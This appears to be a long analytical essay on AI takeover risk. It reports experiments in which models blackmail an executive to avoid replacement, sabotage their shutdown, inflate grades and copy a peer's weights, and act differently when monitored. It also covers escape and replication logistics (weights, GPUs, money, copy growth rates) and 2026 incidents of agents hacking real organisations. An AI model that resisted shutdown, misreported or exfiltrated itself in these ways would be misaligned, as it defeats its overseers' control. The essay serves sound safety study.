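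When success is nearly certain, most of the calculation above stops mattering. At p = 99%, s = 1 and f = −1, trying is worth 0.98, so the system should try unless it values cooperation almost as much as total success. Its inhibitions matter less too, because a system that could take over in many ways can probably find one it doesn't object to. It then needs only a slight preference for having taken over. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic literature assumes this situation, usually by imagining a single superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. His earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues that the trade-offs become much more complicated without that assumption. This fits Tarsney's finding that the value of power is most predictive for agents within reach of near-total power.

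Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that, if AI capabilities rose extremely fast, the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive strategic advantage, which could make a takeover easy. But the agent would face the defences that exist by then, including slightly weaker AI systems that watch for suspicious behaviour and strong systems at competing companies.

Those defences rely on AI systems to guard other AI systems, and the guards could side with the system they are supposed to restrain. In what Carlsmith calls a "global vulnerability condition", people keep control only because AI systems choose not to seek power or are actively restricted. He expects the default path to superintelligence to lead to this condition, even if no single system ever has a decisive strategic advantage.

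There is a reasonable argument that having many powerful agents would lead to less conflict. Because fighting is wasteful, agents of similar strength can often get more from bargaining and obeying common laws than from trying to seize everything. That is, c would be high and p low for each of them. But this would protect people only if they still had something to bargain with, or if the laws that the AI systems found useful also covered them.

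The formula also shows why safety need not depend on perfect values or perfect restraints. Developers can change a system's goals, which Carlsmith calls motivation control, or change what it can do, which he calls option control. Societies use both against crime when they teach children that stealing is wrong and put locks on doors, and neither would work nearly as well alone.

### Making cooperation pay

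Another approach is to offer a misaligned system more for cooperating, without changing its goals. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein developed this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They model people and misaligned AI systems as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to war.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. A system could then sell its work and spend the money on its own goals. Each trade would be small, but attacking humans would put all future trades at risk. They argue that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to change the incentives. Their case rests on human safety and doesn't require AI systems to have any welfare.

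If trade raised c from 0.1 to 0.6, the threshold would rise from 10% to 60%. This could deter a system with, say, a 20% chance of success from trying to take power.

But money is a form of power. Suppose the same deal also raised the system's chance of taking power from 5% to 65%, because it could now hire people and buy computers. An attempt that wasn't worth making before the deal would then become worthwhile. A safe deal has to raise the value of cooperation faster than it raises the chance of a successful attempt, which probably means limiting what AI systems can own or buy.

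Deals also do little to deter a system that could easily take power, since people can't offer it more than it could take. And the gains from trade may shrink as AI systems improve. A system that does nearly everything better and more cheaply than people might still benefit from some human services, but it could gain much more from the land and electricity that people use.

It's also unclear why a system would believe the offer, since developers control its memory and training, governments can repeal laws, and researchers routinely give models false information in tests. A promise raises c only as far as the system trusts it. Keeping small promises now might help build a track record.

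Anthropic has made one such promise in its constitution for Claude, the document that describes how the model should behave. The company tells Claude that it will try to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models it no longer sells, even if Anthropic closes. This would give a system that cared about its own survival less reason to resist retirement. But Kahn (2026) points out in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the promise might also give Claude the idea that preventing the deletion of models is an important goal.

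### Attempts with no real chance

All of this assumes that a system can judge its chances and its interests fairly well. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) argues that AI systems may make dangerous attempts to take over before they have any plausible chance of succeeding, because their abilities are uneven. A model may be excellent at hacking, where it can check whether each step worked, but poor at judging whether a particular intrusion would bring it closer to lasting power.

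A system that tries to take power whenever it estimates at least a 60% chance of success will try if its estimate is 70%, even if the real chance is 1%. The takeover would almost certainly fail, but some steps of the plan could still work and cause a lot of damage. METR found that agents do worse on work that can't be checked automatically, which makes such an overestimate plausible.

Taylor also thinks that models may come to seek power for its own sake, either because reinforcement learning has rewarded it or because they have adopted the persona of someone who enjoys it. Such a system might value the attempt even if it failed. If it prefers a failed attempt to cooperating, it would try to take power however low its chance of success.

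The persona route has some experimental support. *Probing power-seeking in LLMs* reports training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,000 examples of a Machiavellian character at work. The model then showed power-seeking behaviour in many other areas, without becoming strongly misaligned in general. Training on a narrow set of examples can therefore make a model seek power more broadly, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training does this, since the researchers chose the examples for that purpose.

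Taylor expects misguided attempts to become dangerous earlier than well-judged ones, and recommends more work on option control. I think this follows from his premises, because penalties and deals are much less useful against a system that misjudges its chances, while a computer it can't break into stays secure whatever the system believes. Hopeless attempts might serve as warning shots and lead people to improve their defences, but that would be little help to the victims of the first ones.

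### Blackmail under threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known test of how models react to replacement, gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

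This looks a lot like the case where c is close to zero. The model would be replaced if it cooperated, and it could try to prevent that through blackmail. But the researchers had deliberately removed most of the alternatives, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would choose blackmail in an ordinary office. Anthropic said at the time that it had no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

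According to Kahn, later work from Google DeepMind, published in March 2026, suggests that the blackmail and similar behaviour reported earlier stemmed largely from prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its original goal. The team found that the risk dropped to almost nothing without such language, and that the prompts businesses use almost never contain it.

That is good news about current products, and it weakens the claim that models have a general wish to survive. It is less of an objection to the instrumental argument, which implies that the more a system cares about a goal that replacement would frustrate, the more it will resist being replaced. It is still unclear whether longer and more demanding work will give models such strong goals without anyone writing them into a prompt.

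### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the mechanism in 7 of 100. In later tests with more models, Palisade found settings in which the sabotage rate reached 97%, even though it had instructed the model not to interfere.

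Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tried to determine whether the models avoided shutdown to preserve themselves or just to finish the maths. It used a similar environment and mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it immediately took the step that led to shutdown.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
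|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown will also wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the model's resistance. In many of the other runs, the model tried to save its results or submit its answers early, which Palisade would not have counted as sabotage. But in some runs in the second row, it did try to disable the shutdown script. Whenever it failed to comply in that row's runs, it mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress in its written reasoning.

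With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also showed no resistance across more than 500 runs. Google DeepMind concluded that the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and was better evidence of accidents than of a model pursuing its own agenda. Palisade's clarified instructions had not removed all resistance, and they also worked less well than Google DeepMind's when both were used in Google DeepMind's environment. The exact wording therefore matters a great deal, which is a worry for anyone writing instructions for a real agent.

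In the discussion below the post, one critic objected to the finding, arguing that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is following exactly the reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. Clear instructions can outweigh that reasoning in one case, the critic said, but developers can't list every harmful step that might help with a task. A respondent said that this narrow reasoning, tied to the task at hand, differs from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the experiment gave no evidence of the latter.

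I think both are right about the experiment, but they disagree about what comes next. Palisade's researchers also attribute much of the resistance to a drive to complete the task. The critic expects that drive to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, an effect these tests could not measure. Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is also statistically consistent with a true resistance rate as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million shutdowns.

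Giving shutdown absolute priority is not a complete answer for more capable agents either, because an agent that values shutdown too highly could waste its effort getting people to press its shutdown button. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown, even at a cost to themselves.

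### Protecting another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models could protect another model only by doing their task badly, so a wish to finish the task can't explain the results.

Each model worked as an agent for a fictional company called OpenBrain. In some scenarios it had to grade another agent whose work was so poor that an honest grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. In others it had to move or delete files on a server that held the other agent's weights. The model could also read a record of how the two had got on in earlier trust games, summarised as a score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, explains that the researchers chose games unrelated to the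 task so that the model would be less likely to see the other agent as useful for it.

All eight models sometimes protected peer models without being asked. They inflated grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied weights to another server, or behaved properly only when they expected monitoring. They did this even for peers with a poor record, and more often for trusted ones. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of runs, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly instead, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal.

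Models also treated their own shutdown differently when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs on average when its context included information about a peer, compared with 1% when it didn't.

Some scenarios leave room for an innocent explanation. In the deletion test, the company's notice tells the agent to clear a server's disk without mentioning the weights. A careful human administrator with no feelings about the model might well move it somewhere safe before wiping the disk. The follow-up therefore includes a control that replaces the weights with a customer database, since a model that rescues any valuable file isn't showing loyalty. Ambiguity is a much weaker explanation for giving false grades or switching off a mechanism put in place under company policy.

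The researchers also found that the effect did not depend on their own test software. Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied a peer's weights when it ran inside Gemini CLI, a tool that companies use to build real agents. The company and the emergency in the test were still fictional.

An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, repeated the main tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, but its size was less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different numbers when it ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same setup, perhaps because Google had updated the model. The 99.7% figure is therefore best read as a result for one version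 of one model.

In the most useful part of the replication, researchers kept the relationship the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models they tested, protection of the human and of the AI peer did not differ significantly. This counts against the idea that AI systems are taking each other's side against people. The behavior looks more like an excessive reluctance to harm a colleague, which is still a problem if the model's job is to report accurately on that colleague's work.

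More reasoning did not reliably reduce peer preservation. It rose with reasoning effort in Gemini 3 Flash, fell in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and followed no consistent pattern in the newer Kimi K3. When either Kimi model showed the behaviour, its reasoning usually included a statement that it was going against its instructions and a justification for doing so. This was true of 99% of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts that showed the behaviour. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally showed less peer preservation, though the decline was uneven.

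Kimi K3 is the newest model in these tests. The tests don't include the strongest closed models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, and the changes in Gemini 3 Flash are a good reason not to assume that the old rates carry over. The replication connects the effect to a real event, the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions to help one another, but similar behaviour can have a different motive.

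Peer preservation is odd in terms of the formula, because saving the peer did not help the model with its assigned task and gave it no obvious power. More likely, the models valued the peer itself to some degree, or acted as though they did. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why it happens. The possibilities include role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm, and a real preference for preservation. Whatever the cause, the behavior matters for Carlsmith's worry about AI systems that guard other AI systems, because a guard that gives false reports out of misplaced kindness is no more useful than one that has joined a conspiracy.

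### Role-play and real motives

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals, and often lacked a clear theory that their observations could have refuted. Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in work on AI.

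The blackmail test is especially open to this criticism. Its inbox contains a secret affair and a deadline for the model's replacement, which resembles the start of a thriller. Language models are trained on many thrillers, so the model may be continuing the story the way such stories usually go. In the shutdown test, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 89% of the runs in which it failed to comply despite the advance instruction.

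But the evidence suggests that models behave worse when they take a scenario to be real, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they misbehaved mainly because they saw through the fiction. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. What a model writes is imperfect evidence of what it believes, so Anthropic also tried changing the belief directly. Amodei reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that when researchers altered a test model's inner workings to make it think nobody was evaluating it, it became more misaligned.

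Knowing that an agent is role-playing is also only somewhat reassuring once it has real tools, because a model that copies files while playing a rebellious computer has still copied them. The explanation matters more for predicting what the model will do next. A model playing a role may stop when the scene changes, while one with a lasting goal would keep looking for ways to achieve it.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defends contrived tests against the criticism that they "entrap" models in situations where bad behaviour is the logical next step. He argues that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers notice only afterwards. In one experiment with real training environments, Claude cheated despite instructions not to, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and went on to behave destructively in other ways. Changing the instructions to permit cheating prevented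 the destructive behaviour, because cheating no longer implied that Claude was bad.

Amodei is nevertheless sceptical of the classical argument for power-seeking. As he describes it, a model trained on many different tasks learns that power helps with all of them, and it applies that lesson outside training. He thinks this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. The argument assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal and derives its methods from that goal alone. Anthropic's research suggests to him that models instead inherit a wide range of humanlike personas from their training text. On this view, later training mostly selects among those personas, and it can also teach a model how to go about its work.

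This is a serious objection to using the threshold to predict what present models will do. A system with many competing motives may have no stable s, f or c to put into the formula, and changing a sentence in its instructions can move its compliance from 7% to 100%. But Amodei notes that models become more coherent as developers train them for longer tasks, which should make the formula a better guide to later systems than to the ones in these experiments.

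Amodei's own worry needs fewer assumptions. In his view, training produces many strange behaviours. Some will be persistent and coherent, and some of those will be destructive. A model might copy the rebellious machines of science fiction, take a moral principle to a terrible extreme, decide that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else, or simply have a power-hungry personality. He doesn't think such outcomes are inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but he thinks they are likely enough to need serious precautions. A system of this kind could try to take power even when the expected results were clearly worse than those of not trying.

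## Getting computing power, copies and money outside human control

People will normally shut down an AI system they catch trying to take power. Its chance of success therefore depends a good deal on whether it can keep running when its developer wants it to stop. A system that ran secretly on its developer's own computers would already have hardware and electricity. One that left those computers would need a copy of its weights, chips to run them on, money to pay for the chips, and some protection against removal.

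### What it takes to keep running

Developers keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and guard them closely, because anyone who has the weights can run the model. The files are also large. Those of Qwen3.5-122B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, take up about 119 gigabytes, according to the Palisade Research study *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). That model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. An AI system whose weights are not public could copy an open-weight model instead of stealing its own weights, but the copy would be a different and usually weaker system. It would help with the first system's goals only if the first system managed to pass them on.

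Running a capable model also takes specialised chips, mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), with enough memory to hold the weights. Few servers reachable over the internet have them, so a system can't run on every badly protected office computer it breaks into. It could rent GPUs from a cloud company, but it would need an account, an identity that passes the company's checks, and a regular income.

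An AI system could start with a small income. Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100 GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year, and one A100 was enough for the smallest model that copied itself in their tests. Qwen3.5-122B needs two of the newer H100s, which cost $5 to $8 an hour, or about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. A system that can do a programmer's work might earn that much, but it would compete with AI systems that companies sell openly and run more cheaply, so its profits would probably be small. Fraud might pay better, but it would give banks and the police a reason to look for the system.

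AI agents are getting more opportunities to handle money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that a growing share of new tools let agents make transfers and trades themselves, while older tools mostly let them read data.

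All these sums are tiny compared with what AI companies spend. A million dollars a year would rent between 57 and 114 A100s. According to *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year. A rogue system that reinvested a profit of 10% a month would grow about threefold a year, so it would fall further behind.

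Protection against removal is the hardest of these needs to assess. Making a new copy involves a large file transfer and then heavy GPU use, both of which a defender can see. But AI companies routinely do both, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. People might also protect a system. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines human allies who rent servers and buy property on behalf of AI systems. Everything would legally belong to a person, so the authorities would find it hard to see what was going on.

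### The arithmetic of copies

Training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it for a while, so whoever controls the computers that trained a model can run a great many copies of it.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Generating one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), because the computer multiplies and adds roughly once for each parameter. Training takes about 6N operations per token. The computer has to process the text, which costs 2N, and then work out how to adjust every parameter, which costs about twice as much again. If the training text contains D tokens, training costs about 6ND operations in total. The same budget would therefore generate

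6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

A bigger model takes more computing power to run and proportionally more to train, so the ratio between the two doesn't depend on the model's size.

Suppose D is ten trillion tokens, so the budget is enough to generate 30 trillion. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second, perhaps fifteen times as fast as a person talks, would write about 1.6 billion a year if it never stopped. The budget is therefore enough to run about 19,000 copies for a year. If the training took three months, the same computers could run four times that many copies at once, or about 76,000.

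Two factors missing from this estimate would reduce the number of copies. Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training, because they spend more time fetching data from memory, and long documents require extra computation that the 2N rule omits. Developers also use a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning after the main training run. The 6ND rule omits this, and including it would raise the number. A "copy" here means one stream of work. A single set of weights can serve many streams at once, so 76,000 copies would not need 76,000 sets of files. They also would not do the work of 76,000 employees if the model often fails or needs several attempts.

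Karnofsky's estimate is much larger. He assumed that a human-level system would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year, which he compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The difference comes from his training figure, which is about 17,000 times the 6 × 10^25 operations needed to train a trillion-parameter model on 10^13 tokens. His figure for running the system matches what a trillion-parameter model needs to write 50 tokens a second. He based the training figure on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra about what training human-level AI might require in the 2030s. If such systems need much less computation to train, they will arrive sooner but with fewer copies.

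Amodei expects a number in between. He writes that by about 2027 the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Recent growth makes that plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold. If one developer's capacity to run agents also grew 4.6-fold each year, 76,000 copies would become about 350,000 after one year and 1.6 million after two.

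All of these figures describe what a developer could run in its own data centres. A system that escapes no longer has those data centres and starts with whatever it can rent or steal, perhaps a few dozen GPUs. The figures are therefore a better guide to what could happen if AI systems gained control of a developer's computers than to what an escaped system could do in its first months.

Karnofsky thinks an escaped AI system could be dangerous even if it started small. If people deliberately used little of the world's computing power for AI, the rest would be available to any escaped system that could pay for it. Karnofsky says Carl Shulman calls this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The system could make a few copies of itself, earn money, rent more servers and repeat. In late 2026 companies are using AI chips about as fast as they can get them, so an escaped system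 would have to outbid paying customers. This makes it harder for the system to grow by renting servers, but it also means more AI systems are already running, and some of them might cooperate with the escaped one.

### Tests of replication

Safety researchers began to treat this kind of escape as a separate danger a few years ago. Air and colleagues trace the idea to METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", which described a class of agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Anthropic's safety policy at first listed autonomous replication as a capability that would require stronger safeguards. A 2024 revision made it only a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI also moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release. Models got much better at autonomous replication over the same period.

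AISI's RepliBench (2025) broke replication into separate skills and tested each one. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining money, computing power and model weights, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there. Individual tasks include buying computing time from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial companies require. On 15 of the 20 groups, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

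AISI later tracked progress on 11 of the tasks. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

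In May 2026, Air and colleagues instructed models to break into a server, install a working AI system there, and check that it answered questions. The open-weight models copied themselves. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B.

| Model | Working copy, leaving out refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
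| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

Refusals make a big difference to some of these results. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-122B each declined the task in more than half of their runs. Air and colleagues don't think people should rely on refusals, because they were inconsistent and anyone can train them out of an open-weight model.

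Nearly all the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.6 was in installing the copy, one of the stages models had struggled with most in AISI's tests the year before. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of the 36 runs where it didn't refuse and produced 29 working copies.

In another experiment, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B, running on a machine in Canada, one instruction and then left it alone. The model copied itself to a server in the United States. That copy made another on a server in Finland, and that one made a third on a server in India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

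These targets were much easier than real ones. Each had a single simple weakness and no other defences, the researchers told the models where to find it, and every server had suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think finding such servers on the real internet would probably be the main obstacle.

The models were also following instructions, so the tests measure whether they can replicate, not whether they would choose to. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempt in its own tests by the end of 2025. Some experiments have produced attempts under special conditions. In one from 2024, cited by Air and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that described plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, the model copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. This fits the earlier point that a system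 has more reason to take risks when cooperation means losing its goals. It also shows how much the rate of copying depends on what the system believes is about to happen.

### How fast copies could spread

A population of AI copies grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. If the average is below one, the population dies out.

When Air and colleagues ran the chain many times with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, partly because the targets differed. At 6%, each copy would have to attack about 17 suitable servers to produce one more. Installing a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes. If each attempt took an hour and nobody noticed for ten days, a copy could make 240 attempts and produce about 14 new copies. Time is therefore not much of a limit, even for a fairly weak model.

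The supply of servers is a much tighter limit. A population that grew from one copy and doubled every hour would pass 16 million in a day. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, the world had about 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest GPUs at the end of 2025, which provided roughly 40% of all AI computing power. Many of them are in large data centres whose owners would quickly notice if the chips stopped doing their usual work. A rogue population would probably take over the most poorly protected GPU servers within days and then grow much more slowly, unless it could break into well-defended networks or pay for more chips.

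This makes hacking skill very important, because it determines how many of the world's chips a system can gain access to and could also bring in money.

### How good AI systems are at breaking in

AISI measures models' cyber skill partly by estimating how long each task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than the trend predicted. Both models completed nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, so those tasks can't measure how much better later models are.

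AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview solved a 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. But the networks were small, nobody was defending them, and AISI gave the models access to them at the start.

AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger protections, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both models solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that took part in this summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, failed every time.

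That result weakens the objection that AI systems succeed only against targets that researchers have made easy. The replication tests came earlier and used weaker models.

AISI turned off the models' safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers could not get the same performance. This is less reassuring for a rogue system, because some of the most important safeguards are separate programs that the developer runs alongside the model to block dangerous requests, and an escaped copy of the weights would run without them.

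### Attack and defence so far

The record of real attacks is less alarming than the test results. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. This made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found that they exploited no new weaknesses. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

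Defenders also use AI. Large software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. At the start of November, officials had not seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited. Epoch AI polled American adults in June and September and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But the polls came before most of the autumn attacks and would miss many attacks on companies.

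A week after its November report, the NCSC sounded much more worried, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the strongest models changes the risk for every organisation.

The two statements are about different attackers. In November the NCSC was describing criminals with cheap models, and basic precautions work well against them. The December warning is about models that could defeat a much better protected network. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that gap holds, criminals will have something like GPT-6 Astra's abilities by around the middle of 2027, and organisations have until then to improve their defences. They would not have that time against a rogue system that was itself one of the strongest models, which is possible.

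Good security practice also protects only the organisations that follow it, and an AI system looking for places to run needs only some insecure networks. The most useful defences against such a system are those of the relatively few companies that own large numbers of GPUs.

### Intrusions by Anthropic's models

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during tests. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

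Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), judged the models' behaviour misaligned, even though the incidents look like accidents because a person who believed they were in an exercise might have done the same. It reached this judgement because the models had played down evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

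In August AISI reported that in a small number of its own test runs, agents given internet access for a cyber test went well beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring before resuming most of its work in the autumn. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these new safeguards.

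These cases are good evidence that current agents can break into real organisations and sometimes do so without anyone intending it, but they are weak evidence about rogue replication. Anthropic's models were trying to finish the tests they had been given, and the company's account does not describe them collecting servers or money for later use. Keeping access to a network for months while its owners try to remove the intruder also takes different skills from breaking in once, and these incidents did not test those skills.

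### Could a swarm take over the internet?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). A botnet is a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely. Amodei was extrapolating from the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together. The period he gave, March to September 2027, has not started yet.

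Many security experts were unconvinced. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel complained that Amodei had not shown the steps that would turn the idea into reality. Sabin also points out that OpenAI had turned off its agents' safety classifiers for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

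Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, raised the most useful objection. He said a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power, and called this need "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, because the hijacked devices do simple work. If a swarm uses a commercial model, the company that sells the model can monitor the swarm and cut off its access. If it uses an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the chips.

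Lee's leash limits how many agents can run more than how many machines they can hijack. An infected home router can't run a language model, but it can take part in an attack directed by an agent on a GPU server. A few thousand agents might therefore control a botnet of millions of ordinary devices. Shutting down the agents' servers would stop the botnet from adapting to its opponents, but the infected devices would still need cleaning.

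Not all of the experts dismissed the danger. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage, because compromising a few widely used software suppliers would affect organisations worldwide. Such damage is more plausible than a takeover of the entire internet, and bad enough to justify much of Amodei's concern.

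Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be less than the trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise, although Amodei expects the potential damage to keep growing as models improve. A botnet also mostly gives its controller the power to disrupt things, and would not easily provide the large, reliable supply of GPUs that a growing population of AI systems needs. The system might use the botnet to extort money, but it would still have to buy or rent chips, and the sellers or owners could find out who their customer was.

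## Many agents acting together: the 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents found one another, divided the work and continued for days before OpenAI realised what they had done. OpenAI calls it the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

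Some people who have read the evidence see an early form of AI systems seeking power together, while others see a badly secured test in which software cheated to get a better score.

### What copies gain by working together

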